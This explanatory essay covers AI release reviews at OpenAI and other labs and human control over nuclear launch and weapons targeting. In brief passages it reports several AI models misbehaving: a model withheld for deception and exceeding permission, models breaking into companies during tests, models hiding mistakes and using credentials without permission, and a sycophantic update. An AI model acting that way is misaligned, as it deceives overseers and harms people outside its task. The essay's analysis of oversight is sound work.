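In 2021 OpenAI and its main investor, Microsoft, set up a review process run by a joint Deployment Safety Board. According to Microsoft, the board reviews powerful models before their first release or before another product uses them, and it reviewed GPT-4. But in late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without waiting for the board's approval. Madhyamam Online, an Indian news site, reported that OpenAI had advised against the test.

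Complaints from users in India appear to come from the same test. Fortune (2023) found a post from 23 November 2022 on Microsoft's support forum in which a user reported that a chatbot named Sydney had called her "irrelevant and doomed". Semafor reported that another user said the bot should be removed or fixed, and that the customer service representative who replied seemed not to understand what was happening. Microsoft launched the new Bing in February 2023, and users in the United States soon met the same hostility.

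Microsoft first denied that the Indian test had used GPT-4, and later confirmed that it had. OpenAI's board seems to have found out by accident. According to The New Yorker, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, an employee asked board member Tasha McCauley about "the breach" as she left a meeting. Altman had briefed the board for hours without mentioning it.

Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified about the test during Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to a summary by AIChief, she said the model itself posed no significant risk, but she wanted OpenAI to get used to following its safety process before models became more powerful. No one can know whether the joint board would have refused the test. But requiring the board's approval couldn't protect anyone if a partner that already had the model could go ahead without it.

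#### The disputed exemption for GPT-4 Turbo

OpenAI's directors also had trouble finding out what the joint board had approved. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* recounts that in winter 2022 Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one. According to Gizmodo, a director discovered the misstatement by asking for documentation of the approvals.

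The next dispute was over GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. Windows Central, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, describes a screenshot in which Altman told the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, that OpenAI's lawyers thought the model didn't need the joint board's review. Murati asked the general counsel, who replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression".

Murati testified in the Musk case in May 2026, apparently about the same episode. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that lawyers asked her whether Altman had told the truth when he said the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the review, and she answered "no". Her testimony is stronger evidence than an anonymous account, but it only shows what she believed about Altman's honesty, and he may have misunderstood the lawyers.

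OpenAI's reply to the wider criticism relies on a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which found that the board's decision to fire Altman in November 2023 "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" (Fortune, 2024). That finding doesn't address whether GPT-4 Turbo needed approval.

#### GPT-4o's week of tests

OpenAI held a review of GPT-4o, but its leaders had already set a May 2024 launch date, and the company invited staff to a launch party before testing began. According to a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal, safety staff felt pressured to hurry and compressed the tests into one week despite complaints from employees. One person told the Post that "we basically failed at the process."

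A member of OpenAI's Preparedness team acknowledged that the schedule was "squeezed" but said a week was enough to complete the tests. His team had rehearsed them and had evaluators ready in several cities. It had also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results. A company spokesperson denied cutting corners and said OpenAI would allow more time in future.

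If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI also planned to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was sensible because it made the newest version much easier to reject. But OpenAI had already decided to launch, so the reviewers were only choosing between versions.

#### What has changed since

Nover's *OpenAI announces next model and new safety committee* reported that OpenAI's board formed a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Testing has become much more extensive. OpenAI says it spent weeks on red teaming, in which testers try to defeat a model's safeguards, for GPT-5.6 Sol, released in June 2026. It also says it used 700,000 hours of processor time on tests, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Names Ex-Uber India Head Prabhjeet Singh As India MD* (2026). The decision on GPT-6 Astra took nearly four weeks.

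The US government is also seeking access to AI models before release, through an executive order of 2 June 2026 described in Mint's *Microsoft says regulatory oversight of AI essential*. A company can still set a launch date before its reviewers have seen the results, and at OpenAI the CEO still makes the release decision.

### Known holds since 2019

The first well-known hold was on GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI published only a small version at first because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam or to impersonate others. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had no safety framework at the time, so it made this decision without a formal checkpoint.

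The table below covers general language models that a developer held back, restricted or withdrew between 2019 and December 2026. It leaves out image and voice generators, and delays with known commercial or technical causes. "Blocked" means the developer refused to release a finished model and hadn't released it by the latest report. "Delayed" means the developer released the model later or still intends to.

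| Type | Model | Date | Who decided | Formal checkpoint? | Stated reason | Length and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | GPT-6.1 Astra | Sept 2026 | OpenAI's CEO or designee, under its rules | Yes | Deception, exceeding permission | Still withheld in November |
| Delayed | GPT-2 | Feb 2019 | OpenAI | No | Fake news, spam | Nine months, then full release |
| Delayed | LaMDA | 2021 | Google executives (reported) | Unclear | Safety and fairness | Limited public test in Aug 2022 |
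| Delayed | First Claude | Spring 2022 | Anthropic | No | Safety research first | About a year, then release |
| Delayed | gpt-oss | July 2025 | Altman | Unclear | More safety tests | Under a month, then release |
| Delayed | A Muse model | Reported Sept 2026 | Meta | Unclear | Safety and security | Length not stated |
| Delayed | New Claude models | Nov 2026 | Anthropic | Unclear | Weak misuse classifiers | No fixed end |
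| Restricted | GPT-4 image input | March 2023 | OpenAI | Unclear | Safety | About six months |
| Restricted | GPT-4o media features | May 2024 | OpenAI | Unclear | More safety work | Released in stages |
| Restricted | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Anthropic | Unclear | Too dangerous for the public | About four months, by Amodei's account |
| Restricted | GPT-6 Astra | Sept 2026 | OpenAI's CEO or designee, under its rules | Yes | Critical cyber capability | Released, with cyber functions limited |
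| Restricted | Gemini 4 Argon | Sept 2026 | Google | Unclear | Unclear | Restricted access at launch |
| Withdrawn | Galactica demo | Nov 2022 | Meta | No | False scientific text | Offline after three days |
| Withdrawn | GPT-4o update | April 2025 | OpenAI | No | Excessive flattery | Reversed within days |
| Withdrawn | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Suspended for about 18 days |

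GPT-6.1 Astra could be classified as either blocked or delayed. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, described a delay. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that OpenAI would drop the release and work on making future models safer. The model counts as blocked here because OpenAI set no new date. If OpenAI eventually releases it, the table will contain no blocked models.

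Google's Gemini 4 Argon is the weakest entry. Business Today reported in *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026) that Google announced the model on 30 September with restricted initial access. A company may limit access because a model is dangerous or because the company lacks the computing power to serve everyone.

ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported in mid-September that Meta had delayed the launch, citing safety and security. Meta had an obvious reason for caution, because in August it had disclosed that a Muse model broke into another company during a test, which it attributed to a misconfiguration. But Mark Zuckerberg mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and the delay helped his case that companies could be trusted to slow down by themselves.

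The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a known failure of pre-release review. It made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them too readily, and OpenAI began to reverse it on 28 April. OpenAI later wrote, "We didn't catch this before launch," although some testers had told the company that the model's behaviour felt off. The testers had no agreed measure to support their suspicion, and OpenAI released the update because its standard tests and trials with users looked good.

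### The share of models held back

Fifteen entries in nearly eight years mean little unless we know how many models developers could have held back. One possible denominator is the number of models that have held the record on the Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmark results. These models include GPT-4, o1, GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI held back some functions of GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra but blocked none of the four models.

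However, the index can't measure how often companies block models. Epoch mostly relies on results for models that outsiders can use, so a model blocked before release will usually be missing. A fair denominator has to include models that developers built and refused to release. The following list includes such models for the four developers in the table, from March 2023 onwards.

| Developer | Models counted |
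|---|---|
| OpenAI (11) | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1, o3, GPT-4.5, gpt-oss, GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Anthropic (12) | Claude 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.7; Claude Opus 4, 4.5, 4.6, 5 and 5.5; Mythos Preview; Fable 5; the models held in November 2026, counted as one |
| Google (7) | Gemini 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5, 3, 3.1 and 4 Argon |
| Meta (5) | Llama 2, 3 and 4; Muse Spark; the delayed Muse model |

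That makes 35 models, and 11 of the table's 15 entries fall in this period. GPT-4o appears twice, so the entries cover ten models.

| What counts as a hold | Models | Share of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 1 | 3% |
| Blocked or delayed | 4 | 11% |
| Blocked, delayed or restricted | 9 | 26% |
| Any of these, or withdrawn after release | 10 | 29% |

The share of models held back therefore ranges from one in 35 to more than one in four. The broadest figure falls to 23% without Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5, whose holds may not have been for safety. The list also leaves out many smaller models and updates. Adding them would probably lower every percentage, because few have a known hold.

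Under the strictest definition, developers approved 97% of the models. Claude Code users approve a similar share of prompts, but neither figure measures how many of the approved items were harmful. That number may be low for model releases partly because developers fix many faults before they ask for approval.

Holds have become more common. Three of the 22 listed models from before 2026 had one, compared with seven of the 13 from 2026. The 2026 share is probably too high because of the omitted updates, but seven holds in one year is still a large increase from three in almost three years. Likely reasons include more capable models and the summer's break-ins. Companies may also have become more willing to announce holds, which would explain some of the increase.

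### Why the public record is unreliable

A company that blocks a model before announcing it has little reason to tell anyone. Customers weren't expecting the model, and an announcement would expose the model's faults and reveal the company's plans to rivals. Staff may also drop a model that does badly in early tests without ever submitting it for approval. The true number of blocked models could therefore be much higher than one, in which case the reviews work better than the count suggests.

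The late disclosure of other incidents supports this suspicion. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google disclosed in September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, that Gemini had hacked three companies in May. If a break-in at another company can go unreported for four months, a decision not to launch a model could stay secret indefinitely. The table has no entry for xAI or any Chinese developer, and outsiders can't tell whether those companies never held back a release or did so without announcing it.

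The other bias is that an announced refusal can make a company look good. Some critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity with GPT-2, since calling a model too dangerous to release advertises how powerful it is. Anthropic announced its paused launches 11 days after a stock market debut that raised $81 billion. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* treated the timing as a sign of restraint. Anthropic could equally have chosen it to reassure regulators while the company had the public's attention.

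The refusals may still be genuine. Scripps News reported that Amodei called the setbacks "costly delays", and a decision can be both expensive and good for a company's image. Mixed motives are a harder problem. If a model is late, costs too much to run or barely improves on the previous one, safety is a more flattering reason to give for holding it back. Some entries in the table may be commercial delays that outsiders can't identify, which would make the count too high.

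One bias raises the count and the other lowers it, but there's no reason to expect them to cancel out. The table is best read as a list of holds that companies were willing to admit or reporters discovered.

### What companies would have to disclose

International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Hid Mistakes And Used Credentials Without Permission* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced a formal process in September for investigating and publicly reporting model behaviour that it considers unexpected or concerning. That should reveal more faults, but a list of faults doesn't show which release requests the company refused.

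A complete register of release decisions would show how often AI companies block or delay a release. Each developer would enter a model when it first planned a launch, so that models dropped before the final sign-off were still counted. Before testing began, the developer would record the planned release date, the tests, and the results required to pass them. It would later add the actual results, the advisers' recommendation, the name of whoever made the decision, and any delay or restriction. An outside auditor would check the register against the company's training records to make sure no large model was missing.

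Companies would object that this exposes unreleased products. They could give the full register to a regulator immediately and publish it a year later. In the meantime, they could publish only the totals, which would be enough to calculate an approval rate. To find out whether safety was the real reason for a hold, the auditor would also need the internal messages from the time of the decision, including any about cost or sales.

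Even a complete register couldn't establish that the refusals were correct. To test that, developers would have to keep the refused models and let outside evaluators run the same tests on refused and approved models without knowing which had been refused. If the refused models did no worse, the company was probably holding them back for reasons other than safety, or its reviewers couldn't tell a dangerous model from a safe one.

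## Human control over the decision to launch nuclear weapons

AI companies usually have weeks or months to decide on a release, but a president warned of a missile attack would have minutes. In November 2024 the United States and China agreed that a human must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement covers only the last step in a long process. In the best-known false alarms of the Cold War, people caught the error at earlier steps, where the agreement does not limit the use of AI.

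### The 2024 statement

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, uses the same words in English and lists them among the "common understandings" from the meeting. Each government published its own summary, and the presidents signed no joint text.

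The sentence doesn't mention AI. It relates to AI because, in the same paragraph, the presidents also call for prudence in developing military AI. Neither government defined "control" or "decision", or proposed a way to check what the other was doing.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, made fairly modest claims for the statement. In a briefing published by the White House, he said that the two countries had never made such a statement before, and that he didn't think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. He described a long-term risk that two powers with nuclear weapons and advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in either field. "You need to start somewhere," he told reporters. He had no assurance that Donald Trump's incoming administration would carry the agreement forward.

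Still, China had never said this before, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). A reporter at the briefing pointed out that China had recently refused to join a similar declaration in Seoul, and Sullivan didn't explain what had changed. In July 2024, China had also broken off talks with the United States on reducing nuclear risks, citing American arms sales to Taiwan, according to Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*.

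### Western pledges, an American law and a UN vote

The United States, Britain and France had already promised more than the Lima statement, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In a joint paper for a 2022 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they pledged to keep human control and involvement "for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. "Informing" covers at least some of the work of telling a leader that an attack is under way. The Biden administration's nuclear policy review of the same year made a similar promise.

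Congress added Section 1638, a provision on AI, to the defence authorization act for the 2025 fiscal year, which Biden signed in December 2024. AGORA, a database of AI laws, summarises the section as a policy that AI should not undermine nuclear safeguards, including the checks that an order is genuine. The section also protects the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President", as quoted in Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*. It is officially titled a "Sense of Congress", which normally introduces an opinion rather than an enforceable duty. The policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications, according to *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* by Encode, an advocacy group that helped to develop the section.

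The United Nations General Assembly went further in December 2025. Its resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands human control and oversight over the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications. It also urges nuclear states to publish doctrines that explain how they will maintain this control and affirm that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

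Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* records that Mexico had proposed the text. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea were among the nine that voted against it. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that every nuclear weapons state either opposed the resolution or abstained, which puts China among the abstainers.

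Three governments that had pledged human control therefore voted against a demand for it. This doesn't mean that they want to automate a launch. They could have objected to the resolution's scope, which extends far beyond the launch decision, to its request for details that they normally keep secret, or to its framing as a stopgap until nuclear weapons are abolished. Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* also describes a divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states over the role of AI. Nuclear states seem willing to make promises about the final decision, but not to let others set rules for the system behind it.

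### Whether Trump and Xi reaffirmed it

In May 2026, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* urged Xi and Trump to reaffirm the Lima statement and perhaps extend it. As far as is publicly known, they haven't reaffirmed it.

At the White House in September, Xi said that AI should always remain "under human control". Trump had written that morning that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). Trump's treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had proposed that each country notify the other about AI problems, but that proposal concerned AI in general.

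The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. His version would cover a nuclear strike. But "involved" is weaker than "in control", since an officer who presses a button because software recommends it is still involved.

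No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI). The Chinese news agency Xinhua, as relayed in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. The US therefore described an agreement in 2026 while China described a proposal, whereas in 2024 both governments had published the same sentence.

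Trump and Xi also issued a declaration with Vladimir Putin that day. It repeats that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) found no time frame for the dialogue. Neither clause mentions AI.

### From a sensor to a launch order

The American system is the best documented. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket engine within about a minute of launch, and ground radars pick up the missile later, when it rises above their horizon. Officers at the warning centre check whether the signals are real, and senior commanders assess whether North America is under attack. If they think it may be, they bring the president into an emergency conference, where a military officer describes the prepared options for a response.

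To order a strike, the president proves his identity with a code, and the Pentagon's command centre sends a short encrypted order to the missile crews. The crews check the order against codes in their safes and launch. Crews of land-based missiles can do this within minutes.

A missile from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take 10 to 15 minutes. Detection, assessment and transmission take up much of that time. Robert Gates, who worked in the White House in the 1970s and later ran the CIA, wrote in his memoir *From the Shadows* that a president would have had three to seven minutes to decide. The decision time is this short mainly because the United States keeps the option of launching its land-based missiles before incoming warheads can destroy them. A president willing to absorb the attack and retaliate with submarines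 could wait much longer.

AI could assist at every step while a human still controlled the decision.

| Step | What people do now | What AI could do under the Lima statement |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Check whether a signal is a missile | Classify signals and discard the rest |
| Assessment | Judge whether an attack is under way | Combine all sources into a probability of attack |
| Options | Brief the president on possible responses | Rank the responses and predict the enemy's reaction |
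| Decision | The president orders a strike or declines | Advise |
| Communication | Send the order and check that it is genuine | Route messages and flag suspect ones |

The president can't look at the raw signals in those few minutes. His staff tell him about an attack that machines have detected, and he chooses among options that other people have prepared. Suppose a model puts the chance of attack at 97%, recommends one response and estimates that most of the land-based missiles will be destroyed if he waits. If he then gives the order, he has controlled the decision in the sense of the Lima statement, even though nearly all his reasons came from the model. In the SCHUFA case the European court asked how strongly the lender relied on the score, but the Lima statement has no such test.

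In the communication step, software could wrongly mark a message from a radar station as unreliable, or delay it by two minutes, and the president might then decide without the one report that would have exposed an error. Someone could also cause such failures deliberately. Many experts, including former military officials, have warned that false or corrupted data could "poison" nuclear decision-making and lead to a hasty launch, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

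A human can also make the decision to launch long before an attack. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in case an attack killed its leaders. Once the leaders had activated it, a small crew in a deep bunker could launch the missiles if sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership was lost. The crew would have given the final command, but they would have relied on machines to determine when these conditions were met.

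AI could also improve warning systems. A better classifier might reject false signals that older software accepts, and faster processing could give the president more time to think. The UN resolution warns of the opposite effect, "shortened action and response windows". The outcome depends largely on whether governments use the time saved to check warnings or to act sooner.

### Three false alarms

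#### 9 November 1979

Screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) and three other American command centres showed a large Soviet missile attack. The picture was realistic because it came from an exercise scenario that someone had run on a computer connected to the live warning system.

Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly and found that none had detected a missile. They ended the alert after about six minutes. By then fighter aircraft had taken off, missile crews had received a preliminary warning, and the president's emergency command plane was in the air without the president. If the officers had confirmed the attack, the next step would have been a conference with the president about retaliation.

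#### June 1980

In the early hours of 3 June, screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles launched from submarines, then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. But the number of missiles shown changed without any pattern, screens at different command centres showed different attacks, and NORAD's sensors detected nothing. The duty officers concluded within minutes that the warning was false. They had little time, because a missile from a submarine could have arrived within about a quarter of an hour.

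The same fault returned on 6 June. Engineers traced it to a 46-cent computer chip. The warning computers constantly sent test messages that reported zero missiles, and the chip had changed some of the zeros to 2s.

One false alarm of this period nearly reached the president. Gates recounts that a military aide, William Odom, woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, in the middle of the night to report more than 200 Soviet missiles. Odom then called back and said there were 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute from telephoning Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing. Gates places this in November 1979, but the November alarm happened during the American working day, so June 1980 fits better. If Brzezinski had called Carter, the president would have had only minutes to decide whether to retaliate.

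#### 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker south of Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He gave them his answer after about five minutes, roughly ten minutes before radar could have confirmed or ruled out an attack.

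Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he didn't fully trust the satellite system, which was new. He later said he had been far from certain. Investigators concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket engines.

Specialists disagree about how much depended on Petrov. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer who studied nuclear command, thought Soviet leaders would have retaliated if they had been told of an attack and had a couple of minutes to decide. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, believes Petrov acted correctly but doubts that a different report would have started a war. He points to at least three layers of assessment above Petrov's command centre, and to a Soviet practice of waiting for nuclear explosions on Soviet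 territory before launching. Russia's mission to the UN argued in 2006 that no single officer could have started or prevented a war, because a launch required confirmation from several systems. Russia had a motive to say this, since it made the Soviet system look safe, but the statement agrees with Podvig's account.

On either view, Petrov and the American officers were checking alarms at a stage well before the final decision to launch. No leader had to decide how to respond to any of these alarms, so none of them tested the human control that the Lima statement protects.

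### How much an alarm should change a reviewer's mind

Petrov and the American officers were right to doubt their machines partly because a surprise nuclear attack is so unlikely. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack on a given occasion is 1 in 10,000, and that a sensor detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of occasions without one.

In a million such occasions there would be 100 attacks, and the sensor would detect 99 of them. It would also raise 9,999 false alarms on the 999,900 peaceful occasions. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms would be real. As a formula:

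P(attack given alarm) = (0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0098

When a sensor that is right 99% of the time raises an alarm, the chance of an attack is therefore about 1%. An officer who takes the sensor's accuracy to mean that an attack is almost certain overestimates the chance by a factor of about 100.

A second sensor changes this a great deal if its errors are unrelated to the first one's. If a radar with the same error rates also reports an attack, the chance rises to about 50%, and a third such alarm would raise it to about 99%. If the radar detects nothing when it should detect an attack, the chance falls back to 1 in 10,000. This is why the calls to the radar stations in 1979 were so valuable. It is also a reason not to have one AI model interpret all the sensors, because a fault in the model could produce several alarms that seem to confirm one another. In the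 worst case, the additional alarms would add no evidence to the first.

Political tension also makes an alarm more believable. If the prior chance of attack is 1 in 100 during a severe crisis, a single alarm raises it to 50%. The officer's general knowledge then gives less protection against being misled by a false alarm, even though such alarms may be no rarer. Petrov's alarm came less than four weeks after Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner, when U.S.-Soviet relations were very bad.

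Nuclear warning officers have advantages that a clerk who checks risk scores seldom has. They know that the event on the screen has never happened before, can ask another station whether it has detected the same thing, and can compare the picture with what a real attack would look like. They also find out within half an hour whether they were right. The Polish counsellors had no second instrument to consult, saw profile III too often to find it suspicious, and seldom learned whether they had been right.

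Different clues exposed the false alarms. In June 1980 the display made no sense, and in 1983 the reported attack was implausibly small. The false attack in 1979 looked realistic because people had designed it to, and only the underlying sensor data exposed it. A frontier model that produced a coherent, well-explained assessment could make such convincing errors more common. Officers would then need access to data the model hadn't processed, and enough practice to read it.

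The three cases are weaker evidence of good judgment than they seem, because an officer who dismissed every alarm without looking would also have been right every time. In a 1980 report to the Senate, Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater counted 147 occasions in 18 months when officers had to assess whether a signal might be an attack. None was. Because no real attack has occurred, nobody can tell how often officers would recognise one. The accounts do show that the officers looked for independent evidence and used it.

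The Soviet military did not always reward officers for using their own judgement. Petrov said that his superiors reprimanded him afterwards for failing to keep up his log during the alarm.

### What the statement is worth

Nobody can verify compliance with the Lima statement. Inspectors can count missile silos, but no nuclear power would let a rival examine its command software, and one that did could change the software the day after the inspection. Both sides also gave up little by making the promise, because by Sullivan's account neither was about to do what it ruled out. The statement set up no procedure, and Renshaw and Hunnicutt of Reuters noted at the time that it was unclear whether further talks would follow.

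States can also make such statements and still behave very dangerously. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, points out that the leaders of the five permanent members of the Security Council repeated the line about nuclear war in January 2022, and that Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days later and began to hint at nuclear use. The line concerns only nuclear war, though, and Russia has not fought one.

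Chatham House still values the Lima statement because it eased fears that a major nuclear power might automate launch decisions and showed that the United States and China could agree on something in this area. Easing those fears helps even without verification if each side was considering automation mainly because it feared that the other would automate first. Officials in each government can also cite the statement against any proposal to automate, since their own president has publicly rejected automation. A year later, the General Assembly cited the statement when urging other countries to make similar declarations.

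It has achieved little so far as an opening for talks. Two years later, the three largest nuclear powers have promised a dialogue but set no date, and the United States and China have an unwritten understanding on military AI that each describes differently.

The statement could also do some harm. A government that adds AI to its warning and planning systems can reassure people that a human still makes the decision, much as Austria's employment service called its algorithm a "second opinion". That would be true even if the human could not recognise a false warning. A better agreement would also cover the steps before the decision. Washington could ask Beijing to accept the word "informing" from the Western pledge of 2022. Each government could also declare that it will never tell its leader of an attack based on an AI assessment alone, and that its officers can always access the raw sensor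 data. These promises would be just as hard to verify, but they would at least protect the checkpoints that worked.

### The sole authority of the president

Even if both countries kept their word, "human control" in the United States would mean control by one person. The president can order a nuclear strike without the consent of the defence secretary, Congress or anyone else. The rules are much stricter at lower levels, where no member of a missile crew can launch alone, even though a mistake by the president would be worse.

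The president's sign-off is a weak checkpoint. The president has only minutes to decide, may never have rehearsed the decision seriously, and may be ill, exhausted or irrational. James Schlesinger, defence secretary in the last days of Richard Nixon's presidency, later said he had told commanders to check with him before carrying out unusual orders from the White House, though he had no clear legal power to require this. Officers may refuse an illegal order, but Robert Kehler, a former commander of American nuclear forces, could not tell a Senate committee in 2017 what would happen after they refused.

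Defenders of sole authority argue that a president under attack has no time to consult, and that requiring a second signature might tempt an enemy to kill or isolate the second person. They also want an elected civilian to be in charge. These arguments are strongest for retaliation and much weaker if the United States were to use nuclear weapons first, because the president would not have to decide before incoming missiles arrived.

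In 2018, the legal scholar Matthew Waxman and the political scientist Richard Betts proposed requiring the defence secretary to certify that an order to use nuclear weapons first was genuine, and the attorney general to certify that it was legal. The president can dismiss both officials, so they might hesitate to refuse. But the president would have to persuade them, or find time to replace them, before the order reached the crews.

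## Human approval of targets chosen with AI

None of the Cold War false alarms led to a launch, but in 2003 American missile crews fired on aircraft that a computer had misidentified and killed three airmen from their own side.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is an American air defence system whose computer classifies the objects its radar tracks. An operator must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18.

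The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the first case. The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The battery sent an electronic signal that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. When no reply came, the crew fired in self-defence.

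The missing reply was weaker evidence than it seemed. The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew didn't know about, and the Patriot battery hadn't loaded the codes for a second signal that all coalition aircraft used. The Patriot computer had also used the lack of a reply to classify the Tornado as a missile, so the battery's crew were partly checking the computer's conclusion against the same evidence. Other units could have provided an independent check, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

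The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a Tornado coming in to land met them. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and had taught them little about recognising false alarms. After 12 years of training mainly against ballistic missiles, Patriot officers had also lost some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft, according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

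After the Tornado was shot down, commanders added a checkpoint by putting the launchers on standby, so that the system couldn't fire until someone made a launcher ready. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who led the Army's research into operators' vigilance after the shootdowns, explains in *Patriot Wars* how this failed. Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screen, and the officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the launchers made ready. The officer meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile and hit the F-18 instead. The officer had approved a shot without realising it, much as a programmer can approve a script without knowing what it will do.

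The official inquiries differed on how much the operators' trust in the Patriot system mattered. US Central Command attributed the Tornado's misidentification to its failed transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed the crew's training and the Patriot firing doctrine among several contributory factors. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, criticised the system's largely automatic operation and the training that taught operators to trust its software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

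As with nuclear warnings, real attacks were so rare that the system's alarms were less reliable than its accuracy suggested. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, about one per 20,000 sorties. But they engaged only nine enemy missiles, so two of their 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft.

The crews had reasons to trust the system. None of the nine missiles caused any damage, and a crew that refused to fire at a real anti-radiation missile could have been killed. An Army board still recommended a reprimand for the officer in the F-18 case. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted, because both crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

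The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control. Hawley doubts that this helps unless they also have much more expertise, because in his experience a poorly trained crew leaves an automated system in charge. He warned the Army about this in 1992, but it then reduced both the training and experience of its crews. He also accepts that people who had to approve every shot could not keep up with a mass missile attack.

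### Lavender in Gaza

More recently, the Israeli military reportedly used software called Lavender to identify members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad in Gaza. The main source is *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), a +972 Magazine investigation based on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers identified only by initials. They said that the software scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, it had marked about 37,000 people as possible targets.

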